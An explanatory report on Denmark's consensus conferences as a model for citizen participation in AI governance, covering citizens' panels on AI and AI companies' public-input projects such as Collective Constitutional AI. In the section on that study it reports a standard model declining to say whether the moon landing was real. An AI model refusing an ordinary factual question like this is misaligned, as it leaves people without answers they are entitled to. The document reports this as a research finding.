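# The Danish Board of Technology as a model for public participation in AI governance

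## How the Danish consensus conference works and what became of the Board

The Danish parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to advise it on new technologies and to encourage public debate about them. The Board is best known abroad for the consensus conference, which it first held in 1987. In a consensus conference, about 14 lay people question experts in public on a disputed technology and then write a joint report. This is a form of participatory technology assessment, in which lay people as well as experts study a technology's likely effects. People concerned with artificial intelligence look to the Board because it worked on a problem that AI also raises: specialists understand the technology best, but it affects everyone, and many of the open questions are about what people value. Citizens' panels on AI and some AI companies' projects to gather public views share parts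 of the Danish method, whether or not their organisers took it from Denmark.

*Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) traces the consensus conference to an American model from 1977, in which experts met to assess medical technologies. The Danes gave lay citizens the central role instead. They wanted politicians to understand the social context of new technologies, and they wanted an informed public debate. *Consensus Conference*, the Danish Board of Technology's 2002 description of the method, lists 22 conferences up to that year, on subjects including gene technology in industry and agriculture, food irradiation, infertility, electronic identity cards and road pricing.

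### One conference from start to finish

The best account of a single conference is *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007). Blok sat in the audience in May 2003 when a panel considered environmental economics. Environmental economists put money values on things like clean air and wildlife so that officials can weigh them against costs. The subject was contentious in Denmark. The right-of-centre government had promised "more environment for money", and in 2002 a government-affiliated institute had opened under the statistician Bjørn Lomborg, with cost-benefit analysis as its main tool. Some scientists and left-of-centre politicians suspected that the institute's real job was to justify spending cuts.

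The Board chose its own topics. Each year it asked members of parliament, organisations, businesses and citizens for ideas. According to Participedia's *The Danish Board of Technology Foundation* (2010), an entry in an online collection of participation projects, the governors cut well over 100 suggestions to 20, the staff wrote a two-page report on each, and the governors then picked six or seven. For 2002 they had 172 suggestions and chose six projects. One of these, about how to assign a value to the environment, evidently led to the 2003 conference. The Board reserved the consensus conference for subjects that were current, needed expert input, had clear limits and depended on unsettled attitudes.

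To recruit a panel, the Board would invite, say, 1,000 randomly selected adults to volunteer. From the volunteers it picked about 14, aiming for a mix of age, sex, education, occupation and region. The panel was therefore not a random sample, because the Board chose its members from people willing to give up two weekends and several further days. The staff also tried to exclude "hidden experts". Panel sizes varied somewhat. Participedia records 13 members for the 1993 infertility conference, and its *Danish Consensus Conference on Electronic Surveillance* (2021) records 11 for the surveillance conference.

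A planning committee of six to eight specialists was responsible for keeping the programme balanced. It approved the introductory reading, often written by a science journalist, and drew up a list of possible speakers. The citizens then met for two preparatory weekends with a facilitator who, ideally, was also not an expert in the subject. They studied the material, got to know one another, wrote the questions for the conference and chose the experts they wanted to hear.

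In *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences*, Andersen and Jæger (1999) single out this control over the agenda when they describe the citizens' role (Andersen was a project manager at the Board). The control was limited, because the panel chose from names that the committee had suggested and the briefing could tilt the discussion. The 2003 briefing opened on the assumption that environmental economics would gain influence, which Blok thinks made rejecting it outright look politically naive.

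The conference itself lasted three days according to the Board and four according to most other descriptions, including Blok's. On the first day the experts, normally 12 to 15, gave talks in answer to the panel's questions. The 2003 panel heard 19 experts. Nine were economists by education, and the rest included natural scientists, political scientists, an environmental sociologist, and speakers from a nature conservation group and Denmark's Ethical Council. In the Board's standard timetable, the citizens questioned individual experts further on the second morning, and the audience could also ask questions. The panel then withdrew to write and had a first draft by late evening. Smaller groups reworked the draft while the panel looked for wording that everyone could accept.

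On the last day, the citizens presented their document to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts could correct factual errors and clear up misunderstandings, but they could not change the opinions in the document. The Board then sent it to members of parliament with the experts' written contributions.

The 2003 panel accepted environmental economics as a useful practical tool, provided that economists stated their uncertainties openly, other disciplines helped to design and check the studies, and politicians set the goals of environmental policy and made the ethical judgements themselves.

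Accounts differ on how a panel reaches consensus on such a text. Perko (2025), in *The Danish Consensus Conference*, describes an agreement that grows out of deliberation rather than a majority vote or negotiation. Blok assumes that the 2003 statement most probably came from negotiation and compromise. Nobody outside the panel heard the discussion, and no record of it exists.

### Whom the panel believed

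Fourteen lay people cannot check the technical claims of 19 experts in a few days, so they have to decide whom to trust. Blok is mainly interested in how they chose, and his clearest example concerns the discount rate, the percentage by which economists shrink future costs and benefits when they compare them with present ones. The higher the rate, the less the distant future counts. The environmental sociologist, who had worked with the survey methods that economists use to price nature, suggested a rate of zero. That would have wrecked the economists' calculations, and the suggestion drew them into a debate that showed the panel how far they disagreed with one another.

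The citizens gave the disagreement a prominent place in their document. Parts of the sociologist's talk, on ethics and on the difference between a consumer and a citizen, appeared in it almost word for word. The Board's project coordinator told Blok that the panel had lost some respect for the economists, who seemed unable to listen to its concerns. In an informal survey afterwards, some of the economists made the same complaint about the citizens.

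This could be evidence that lay people can open up a closed field and find its weak points, or a warning that a small panel may follow its most persuasive witness. Blok leans towards the first reading and argues that consensus conferences work best when they bring expert disagreement into the open. But he had to infer the panel's reasoning from the conference papers, what he saw from the audience and one interview with the coordinator, which is thin evidence for why 14 people believed one speaker over another. On either reading, the choice of speakers matters a great deal. No self-declared ecological economist spoke in 2003, although Denmark had several, and the conservation group's representative was almost alone in making the moral case that nature has value in itself.

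### How the format differs from its relatives

Political theorists class the consensus conference as a mini-public. Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, use the term for groups that are small enough to deliberate properly and representative enough to be democratic, though rarely representative in a strict statistical sense. Organisers usually select members by lottery (sortition), often adjusted so that the group resembles the population.

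The citizens' assembly is a larger mini-public, usually with several dozen members or more, that meets over several days or weekends. British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform had 160 randomly selected members, held 50 public hearings and then deliberated for six weekends. In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample before and after briefing and small-group discussion, but do not ask participants to write a joint text. An open consultation admits anyone who comes, so Goodin and Dryzek do not count the roughly 675 open meetings of "GM Nation?", Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified food, as mini-publics.

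| Format | Who takes part | Who sets the questions | What comes out | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | About 14 volunteers, picked for variety after a random mailing | The panel, within the organiser's topic | A joint report | Nobody by law; in Denmark, parliament and parties by custom |
| Citizens' assembly (British Columbia, 2004) | 160 randomly selected citizens | The legislature | A recommendation on the voting system | The voters, in a referendum guaranteed beforehand |
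| Deliberative poll | A random sample of 250 to 500 | The organiser for the survey; small groups for the experts | Figures on opinion before and after | Nobody, unless a sponsor has agreed to |
| Open consultation ("GM Nation?", 2003) | Anyone who turns up | The organiser, with further issues from the floor | A summary of views | The UK government, which issued a formal response |

The Danish format is weakest in the last column. Docking is the link between a citizens' process and the body that decides, and uptake is what that body does with the recommendations. British Columbia wrote the docking into the assembly's mandate, so the proposal went to a referendum, where it narrowly failed. Denmark relied on habit. Its members of parliament had no duty to consider the citizens' reports, though Hendriks says people commonly think they did. The Board's regular contact with parliamentary committees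 still gave its reports a better chance of being considered than most.

### What parliament did with the reports

In 2003, the parliamentary group on environmental policy never discussed the panel's statement. The project coordinator called the lack of interest untypical and disappointing, and Blok points out that the government had already committed to environmental economics.

The main study of the wider pattern is Joss (1998), *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. Joss surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and reported a representative opinion poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. He concluded that participation should help elected institutions assess technology but cannot replace them, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate.

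A Participedia text written in 2001 gives figures from what it calls a recent European study, which it does not name but which may well be Joss's. Of the members of parliament, 75% knew of consensus conferences, and about half of those, or more than a third of all members, had attended one. But only 13% of those who knew the format, or roughly one in ten of all members, thought that it sometimes led to debates or initiatives in parliament.

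However, the conferences appear to have had some successes. Goodin and Dryzek report that those of the late 1980s influenced three decisions: limits on genetic screening in hiring and insurance, the exclusion of genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme, and a ban on irradiating any food except dry spices. They concede that nobody can prove the conferences were decisive. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, find it very difficult to name recommendations that went directly into public policy, despite what foreign admirers have written. The two accounts are compatible, because Parliament passed laws that some panels would have welcomed, but the evidence that it did so because of the panels is weak.

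The conferences also influenced companies. In 1992, a panel objected to redesigning animals to suit existing farming systems but approved of using genetic engineering against incurable diseases. The biotechnology firm Novo Nordisk then reviewed its research strategy and focused on work more likely to win public approval, such as using animals to produce drugs for severe human illnesses.

Perko evaluates the format on many criteria, including legitimacy, participants' capacity-building, timing, institutional commitment and cost. The Danish record on these is uneven, and looks best on what participants gained. The evaluations that Hendriks reviews, which also cover the related German planning cells, found that most people valued the experience and gained knowledge and confidence. Timing was a chronic problem. Participedia describes reports that reached parliament years before it took up an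 issue, or a few months after it had decided. Hendriks puts the cost of one conference at between $70,000 and $200,000, much more than an opinion poll.

### A Danish idea of the common good

Horst and Irwin do not think the conferences should be judged solely by their effect on legislation. They use the word "consensusing" for the active pursuit and expectation of agreement, and argue that in Denmark it developed together with the nation itself. They draw on N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest, poet and politician who wanted a democracy that was *folkelig*, roughly "of the people". He devised the folk high schools, where ordinary people would learn about their common life through dialogue. In this tradition, lay people have their own knowledge of practical life and can see the common interest, whereas experts see from within one field. Left-wing critics of science took up this idea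 from the late 1960s, and the Board came out of that climate.

If this is right, a country that copies the meeting gets only part of what made it matter in Denmark. Hendriks counted at least 50 conferences in 16 countries by 2005 but found little evidence of substantive effects on policy outside Denmark. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States and likewise concluded that the potential of such panels differs greatly between political systems.

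A simpler explanation, however, is that many of the foreign organisers were museums, universities, foundations or advocacy groups, with no standing connection to a legislature. Denmark had both the culture and the connection, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing countries.

Later events in Denmark suggest that culture was not enough. In his New Year's speech of 2002, the prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked a "tyranny of experts" that he saw as a threat to free *folkelig* debate. Three weeks later his government included the Board in a list of expert committees to close, although the Board had spent 15 years making experts answer to lay people. It survived with a smaller budget. Horst and Irwin, writing around 2010, reported that the Board had held its latest consensus conference in 2005, as part of a European project with outside funding, and had no plans for another.

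### From public body to private foundation

EPTA's *Denmark*, a country profile from the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, describes the Board's legal history. The Board began as a statutory body in 1986 and became independent under Act No. 375 of 14 June 1995. The act was repealed in 2012, and the organisation continued as a private foundation. In 2023 it bought and merged with DeltagerDanmark, another Danish participation organisation, and in 2024 it took the name Democracy X.

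Some accounts, including Participedia's entry on the surveillance conference, say the government dissolved the Board a year earlier, in 2011. The repeal of the act gives a more reliable date, and Participedia's entry on the organisation dates the change of name to "Foundation" to 2012. The 2011 date may refer to the decision to close the Board, though the entry does not explain it.

The statute had given the Board state funding and a formal link to parliament. Around 2001 it received about 13 million kroner a year (about $1.7 million at the time). The research minister supervised it, parliament's Research Committee acted as its liaison, and trade unions, employers, local authorities and research councils helped nominate its governors. The Board reported to parliament every year. With this funding and access, it could choose a subject that no minister had asked about, pay for a panel on it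 and still have a recognised route to lawmakers. Democracy X often works with members of parliament, but as a private body. It was once a full member of EPTA and has been an associated member since 2017.

Without a standing subsidy, a panel needs a sponsor to commission it. Hendriks described the trade-off in such commissions in her account of German planning cells, which public authorities order when they have a concrete problem to solve. The sponsor's interest connects the citizens' work directly to a decision, but it also exposes the process to the sponsor's wishes. Denmark's 2025–26 citizens' panel on animal welfare was commissioned in this way. It had 36 members, more than twice as many as the usual consensus panel, which made it closer in size to a small citizens' assembly.

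## Citizens' panels on AI, from Denmark to global assemblies

Many citizens' panels on AI resemble the Danish consensus conference, but their organisers seldom mention it. One of the most active organisers is Tim Davies, research director at Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. In 2026 the United Nations asked what existing work its new talks on AI should build on. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) suggested several examples, none of them Danish, including a climate assembly linked to the COP30 summit, a 2021 dialogue on the internet and two British projects on AI.

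One of the British projects, the People's Panel on AI, comes close to the Danish format. It met for four days around the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its members, who had no particular experience of AI governance, followed the summit's webcasts, questioned experts who had taken part in it, and wrote recommendations. Davies, who led the project, calls it a citizens' review and does not credit Denmark. The similarity alone does not show that the project borrowed from the Danish model.

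*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) mentions the Board by name, but only as a contractor. From late 2022 the European Commission held a series of European Citizens' Panels, organised by a consortium that included the Board, the French consultancy Missions Publiques and several other firms. In 2023, one panel brought together 150 people from across the EU to discuss virtual worlds, the immersive online environments that companies were then promoting as the metaverse.

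Petit and Oleart attended all three weekends and were unimpressed. The Commission asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", so the panel had little room to ask whether the EU should develop them at all. The organisers played a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without offering a critical view. An improvisational theatre group gave comic answers to the members' questions alongside the experts' real ones. In the last session, a member was still asking what the metaverse was. Of the 23 final recommendations, one mentioned binding legislation and one mentioned penalties for companies.

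The study does not describe the Board's role in this panel, so it would be unfair to blame the Board for these faults. But even with the Board in the consortium, the panel's members did not have the same control over the questions and the experts as members of a Danish panel.

### What the Board's successor has done on AI

Democracy X, as the Board is now called, has run two projects on AI, neither of them a consensus conference. In April 2024, it began the first, a national youth dialogue on generative AI (AI that produces text, images and video), with Denmark's Data Ethics Council and the foundation TrygFonden. *De unges stemme i samtalen om generativ AI* ("Young people's voice in the conversation about generative AI"; Holm, Neuhaus and Bitsch, 2025) reports answers from 361 participants, whose average age was 18.6. Democracy X reached them through upper-secondary and vocational schools,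 and they took part on a digital platform.

According to the report, the 361 participants were not a representative sample of young Danes. For example, 222 of them were in the region of Southern Denmark. About half described generative AI as a good help in their schooling, though many said nobody had taught them how to use it. Half said they wanted more knowledge and a clearer public position on its use, a fifth wanted rules, and a tenth wanted deepfakes banned or regulated.

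These are useful findings about what students experience, but the participants did not write a joint text. Staff at Democracy X grouped their answers and drew the conclusions. The organisers also wanted the dialogue to teach participants to think harder about how they used the technology.

On 31 July 2025 Democracy X sent the report to parliament's Children and Education Committee and asked to appear before it. Any Danish organisation can make such a request. Democracy X succeeded the old Board but lacks its formal link to parliament, so it has less direct access to lawmakers.

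A British project on the same subject had a more direct route to policymakers. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions of generative AI, which gathered the views of more than 1,000 students in six weeks. Davies, whose organisation worked on the project, says it led to changes in the government's standards for generative AI in schools, though this is an organiser's own account. Because the department had asked for the students' views and had the power to change the standards, those views had a better chance of influencing policy than an unsolicited report has.

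Democracy X's second project does have a government connection. EPTA lists "citizen labs" running from February to December 2026, held with a Danish university cluster in the context of the government's digital taskforce for AI. The labs are meant to find out what citizens hope for and fear from an AI assistant for Denmark's digital public services, and which values should guide its development. The plan is based on the assumption that the assistant will be built into those services. Citizens can therefore influence how the state introduces it but have little say over whether it should, while a consensus conference could have taken up both questions.

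### The Belgian panel and its critics

Belgium's 2024 panel on AI is a better test of the method because it had a random sample, three full weekends and a government sponsor, and because both critics and sympathisers watched it. The Belgian foreign ministry, working with Missions Publiques and two other firms, invited 60 Belgians to Brussels between February and April, during the country's presidency of the Council of the EU.

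EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, in December 2023, so the organisers hoped the panel would inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029 instead. They asked the members how they saw AI developing in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European politicians and companies should focus on for the next five years. The members tried out AI applications, heard from some of the more than 40 experts involved, worked in small groups on themes from health to defence, and voted on the texts in plenary. They produced nine messages, written as broad "visions" because the organisers had not asked for specific courses of action.

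Petit and Oleart conclude that in practice the panel built support for existing EU policy, which they believe big technology companies had already shaped through lobbying. They call this "citizenwashing", meaning that an authority appears to involve the public but does not seriously intend to use what people say. They base this on attending every session, interviewing organisers, talking to participants and classifying the experts by type of organisation.

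Some of the criticism concerns how the organisers presented the subject. The questions took the further development of AI for granted, and the organisers stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China. Members received no initial briefing or agreed definition of AI, but they did get a list of books, films and television series. It included *Blade Runner 2049*, *Black Mirror*, a book by Microsoft's president and another by a DeepMind co-founder who had become head of Microsoft's AI business. Most of the experts came from research, consulting and business, and Petit and Oleart found none from trade unions or digital rights groups.

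They also saw the organisers intervene during the panel. When one member pointed out that a session on AI in war had discussed Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians, a moderator interrupted and moved to someone else. More seriously, the organisers worried that members were too critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed their choice of experts for the last one to "re-balance" this. Danish planning committees also influenced who spoke, but in Brussels the organisers changed the line-up because of the opinions the citizens were forming.

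The final texts fit this account. The members' observations mention concerns about risk 14 times, but the visions put more weight on European leadership in a global AI race. The visions' economic proposals are mostly for private investment, low taxes and partnerships between government and business.

This is good evidence that the organisers steered the panel, but weaker evidence that the steering produced the result. 60 Belgians might have favoured a competitive European AI industry anyway, and nobody ran a second panel with different experts. The two researchers could also follow only the French-speaking working groups, although they heard the plenaries through interpreters and say that similar arguments came up in both languages.

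The panel also seems to have been less compliant than Petit and Oleart suggest. Davies's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, an account of the launch of its findings, reports that the members were surprised to learn that the AI Act treated deepfakes as low risk, and recommended moving them to high risk. Some people at the launch thought the Act might already cover certain political uses, but the members evidently believed they were disagreeing with a law the EU had only just negotiated. They also called monopolies outside the EU a threat to its economy and wanted global agreement on the ethics of AI, its effect on the climate and social justice. Petit and Oleart say the visions paid little attention to ethical, social and environmental implications. That is hard to reconcile with this list, unless they mean that the panel named these subjects without working out what to do about them. Davies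 himself says the final message, on human contact, lacks depth. He also advocates such panels, and attended while working on a design for a global one.

The organisers explain their choices in the panel's official report, which Petit and Oleart quote. They avoided a strict definition of AI because they wanted to begin with what citizens thought and felt about it, and they intended the results as a "message to society, not just political players". Starting with citizens' views was understandable, but without a definition the members discussed a technical subject with no shared idea of what it was. The message to society did not spread far. The report calls the Belgian media's low level of interest surprising, and Davies saw few journalists at the launch.

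The foreign ministry had promised to pass the citizens' work on to politicians, and members of the European Parliament and a Belgian minister took part in the launch. At the launch, panel members still had to ask what would happen next. Neither Davies nor Petit and Oleart report any decision that followed from the nine messages. The Commission has continued with its own panels and has since received recommendations from one on democratic resilience, as the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* records.

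### A county asks about its own use of AI

In August 2025 a radio station reported that some local governments in Washington State were using AI without clear policies. Snohomish County then asked its residents the narrower question of how the county itself should use AI. *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an event notice from New America, a think tank involved in the project, describes the assembly that followed. Over three weekends, 40 randomly selected residents considered bias, accuracy, transparency, the environmental footprint of data centres, and how AI might improve county services. They spent more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations "with strong consensus".

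Here the client controls the subject that the citizens discussed. The county can write rules for its own staff, and residents can check whether it has done so. Two county representatives were due to speak about the assembly at an online event on 2 November 2026, which suggests that the county was still interested. But the notice does not give a formal response from the county, so it is too early to call Snohomish a case of successful uptake.

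California took a different approach in the same year by opening its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), which carries the governor's announcement, lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The governor's office says the results will help guide policy. An open consultation can reach far more people than an assembly of 40, but the participants choose themselves, so their priorities may not reflect those of the state as a whole.

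Some supporters of citizens' assemblies think work on AI should concentrate at this local level. In a paper published before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies, expressed doubts about the proposals for a global citizens' assembly and argued for local and regional engagement. However, while a county can regulate its own use of an AI model, it has little influence over how a company on another continent builds it.

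### World Wide Views and the designs for AI

The Danish Board had already tried deliberation on a global scale. In its World Wide Views meetings, groups of roughly 100 citizens in many countries met on the same day, received the same information, discussed the same questions and voted on a fixed set of answers. About 4,000 people in 38 countries took part in the first round, on global warming, in 2009. A 2015 round on climate and energy involved about 10,000 people in 76 countries.

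The format is closer to a deliberative poll than to a consensus conference. To compare countries such as Denmark and India, the organisers had to fix the questions and possible answers in advance, so the citizens did not control the agenda or write a common report.

The effect of World Wide Views on policy is hard to establish. In 2009 about nine in ten participants said a deal at the Copenhagen climate summit was urgent, but the summit ended without a binding treaty. Governments reached an agreement in Paris six months after the 2015 round, but they had been negotiating it for years, so the timing alone is poor evidence that the citizens' votes mattered.

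The AI plan most similar to World Wide Views comes from the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, a group of UN agencies, governments, civil society organisations and academics. According to Davies, the coalition intends to hold deliberative polls in more than 100 countries. He does not connect the plan with World Wide Views, but both would face a trade-off between getting comparable results and letting citizens set the agenda.

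Connected by Data examined the alternatives in a 2024 report on global citizen deliberation about AI, which set out five approaches. Davies and Colom (2025), in *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, describe four kinds of activity from that range:

- Collective intelligence tools, which gather and combine the views of large numbers of people.
- Distributed dialogues, in which local groups hold their own discussions and feed the results into a global process.
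- A citizens' review of a global meeting, much like the People's Panel of 2023.
- Citizen rapporteurs, who sit in the rooms where the official discussions take place.

The project started with the idea of a single assembly with members from around the world. One example, the recent climate assembly linked to COP30, chose 100 people by lottery, gave them more than 40 hours of learning and produced policy recommendations. Such an assembly can deliberate in depth, but 100 people are very few to represent the whole world. Distributed dialogues can include many more people, including those without internet access, but somebody then has to draw overall conclusions from hundreds of local discussions. Rapporteurs get closest to the officials, but perhaps have the least time to learn and discuss among themselves.

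All of these designs need some form of docking, or connection to other processes. Davies (2024) explains in *Brussels workshop exploring options for global citizens assembly on AI* that the term comes from the independent evaluators of an earlier Global Assembly on climate. The workshop compared how four earlier processes handled recruitment, learning, deliberation and docking. In his submission to the UN, Davies gives examples of what docking would involve there. Citizens could contribute to the agenda before a meeting and have slots on the main programme, and somebody would track how their input had shaped the discussion and report back to them. These measures would make it easier to see when governments had ignored the citizens' advice, though they would not oblige governments to follow it.

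### The citizens' track and the United Nations

The UN's new process for AI consists of an Independent International Scientific Panel, which reports on the technology, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it. In October 2025, before the first Dialogue, Davies and Colom asked for the Scientific Panel to cover AI's social effects and public attitudes to it, and for a standing mechanism to bring citizens' views into the Dialogue. They pointed to the climate summits, whose structure the UN had largely copied for AI and where campaigners were already asking for a citizens' track.

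Davies, Octavia Field Reid, Susan Oman and Rich Wilson develop the idea in a white paper published on 6 July 2026, the day the Dialogue opened in Geneva. In his summary in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the leaders of AI governance to create docking points, funders to pay for local assemblies and the institutions that would link them to global talks, and practitioners to produce good material for the discussions. He argues that decisions about AI will otherwise lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash.

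The evidence behind the proposal is a case book of more than 80 participatory projects on AI from the previous five years. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) counts over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. This participation shows that ordinary people can and will discuss AI, but it is much weaker evidence that decision-makers act on their views. In his submission to the UN, Davies credits only one of his examples, the British project on AI in schools, with a specific change in official rules.

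The Citizens' Track on AI campaign has an indirect link to the Danish Board. Its listed supporters include Missions Publiques and Deliberativa, which worked with the Board on the European panels, but not Democracy X.

The UN has so far given the campaign access but no permanent place. It took written submissions and accepted the white paper's launch as an official side event. The Dialogue's two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, also spoke at a separate meeting in Geneva on 8 July. Participants there worked on designing a citizens' track, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch*.

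The Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, a report by a civil society project on digital policy, lists the recurring themes of the official summary. They include the gaps between countries in access to AI, the protection of human rights and children, and "multistakeholder engagement", but not a citizens' track. Multistakeholder engagement usually means that companies, charities and universities take part alongside governments. These organisations may speak for members of the public, which differs from choosing people by lottery and giving them time to reach a view. Civil society groups were not satisfied with their own access. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* calls for the "meaningful participation of historically underrepresented groups" at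 the next Dialogue.

That meeting is due in New York in May 2027. The campaign hopes that hundreds of community assemblies will contribute to it, and in September 2026 it held workshops to design a toolkit for them. Others want to give citizens much more power. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global assembly that would control how fast the most advanced AI develops. The campaign's plan is more modest, but at the end of July, Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) reported that the next steps had no dedicated budget.

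## Public input gathered by AI companies

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all run collective-input experiments, in which a developer gathers public views on how its models should behave. The developer can act on those views by changing its models itself, whereas a citizens' panel usually has to persuade somebody else to act on its report. The companies have learned a good deal about what people want from AI, but they have given up very little control over the decisions.

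### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a document setting out how they should behave. In 2023 this was a list of principles. A model picked whichever of two possible responses better fitted a principle and learned from those choices, so a different list should have produced a different model. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which experiments with public participation in technology, asked members of the American public to supply a list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and compares the resulting model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. It cites citizens' juries and assemblies as related methods, but not consensus conferences.

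A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without that filter produced poor data. A Danish panel would instead have spent two weekends learning about the subject.

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The researchers wrote 21 initial statements and generally required participants to vote 30 times before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates,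 nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a new constitution could not give the model any means of reporting it.

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups by their voting patterns, then multiplied the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with each statement. If 95% of one group agreed but only 30% of the other, the statement would score about 0.29. With 90% and 80%, it would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers arrived at that cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

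*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, finds the method promising but cautions that it is a kind of majority rule. The multiplication gave some protection, because either group could keep out a principle it disliked, but it did not protect a minority too small or scattered to form one of the two groups.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

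The two models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. On a test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine areas, including disability. It was also more likely to answer some factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. When people compared how harmful the models were, the gap was only just statistically significant. It is unclear which model did better, because Huang and colleagues label the score "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in their table.

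The bias result is good evidence that a publicly written constitution can improve a model, but weaker evidence that the public had to write it, because Anthropic's staff might have achieved the same result by adding more principles about impartiality. The researchers also did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

Participants mostly agreed, but they voted on general principles without examples of how a model would apply them. They also did not have to decide which of two conflicting principles should take priority. Huang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that discussion among participants might have produced more considered views.

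Anthropic used the public constitution to train a research model, not a product. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the constitution's clauses to help train a model it released.

Anthropic's more recent projects involve far more people but require less of each participant. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how 80,508 users of Anthropic's Claude in 159 countries talked to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears in December 2025. The participants were volunteers and spoke only to the AI.

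At about the same time, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who do not use AI, for Anthropic. AI companies were trusted by 15% to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure for independent experts was 43%. Anthropic (2026) plans to repeat the survey regularly. Neither project asked people to write or revise rules for a model.

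### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* offered ten grants of $100,000 to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners' methods ranged from video discussions to voting tokens, which people could spread across statements to show how strongly they felt. One team used online deliberation to produce chatbot guidelines that had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, even on vaccine information.

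OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) also lists problems the teams ran into. Many found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most had serious trouble reaching people with poor access to digital technology. OpenAI responded by forming a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

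That team's later work concerns the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Spec, and on average participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

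The 80% figure may be too high because the AI model had already learned from data on human preferences, which could have brought its reading of the Spec closer to the participants' views. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They had a reasonable argument for making the final decisions, since someone who ranks single responses does not see what might happen if a model produced political persuasion on a huge scale. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

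*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released in January 2026, contains around 15,000 criteria, many in the participants' own words, for judging responses to 986 prompts. The collection preserves disagreements that an average would hide. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid moral commentary, while another is that it should assess the effects on gender equality. However, participants never saw each other's criteria, so they could not answer objections or be persuaded by them. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the dominant views in the group.

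According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several things they consider.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's forums are the closest of these projects to the Danish format, because participants talked to one another and experts answered their questions. Meta ran them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. According to Landemore's August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the first forum, in 2022, gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two forums on generative AI followed, in 2023 and 2024, and she lists none after that.

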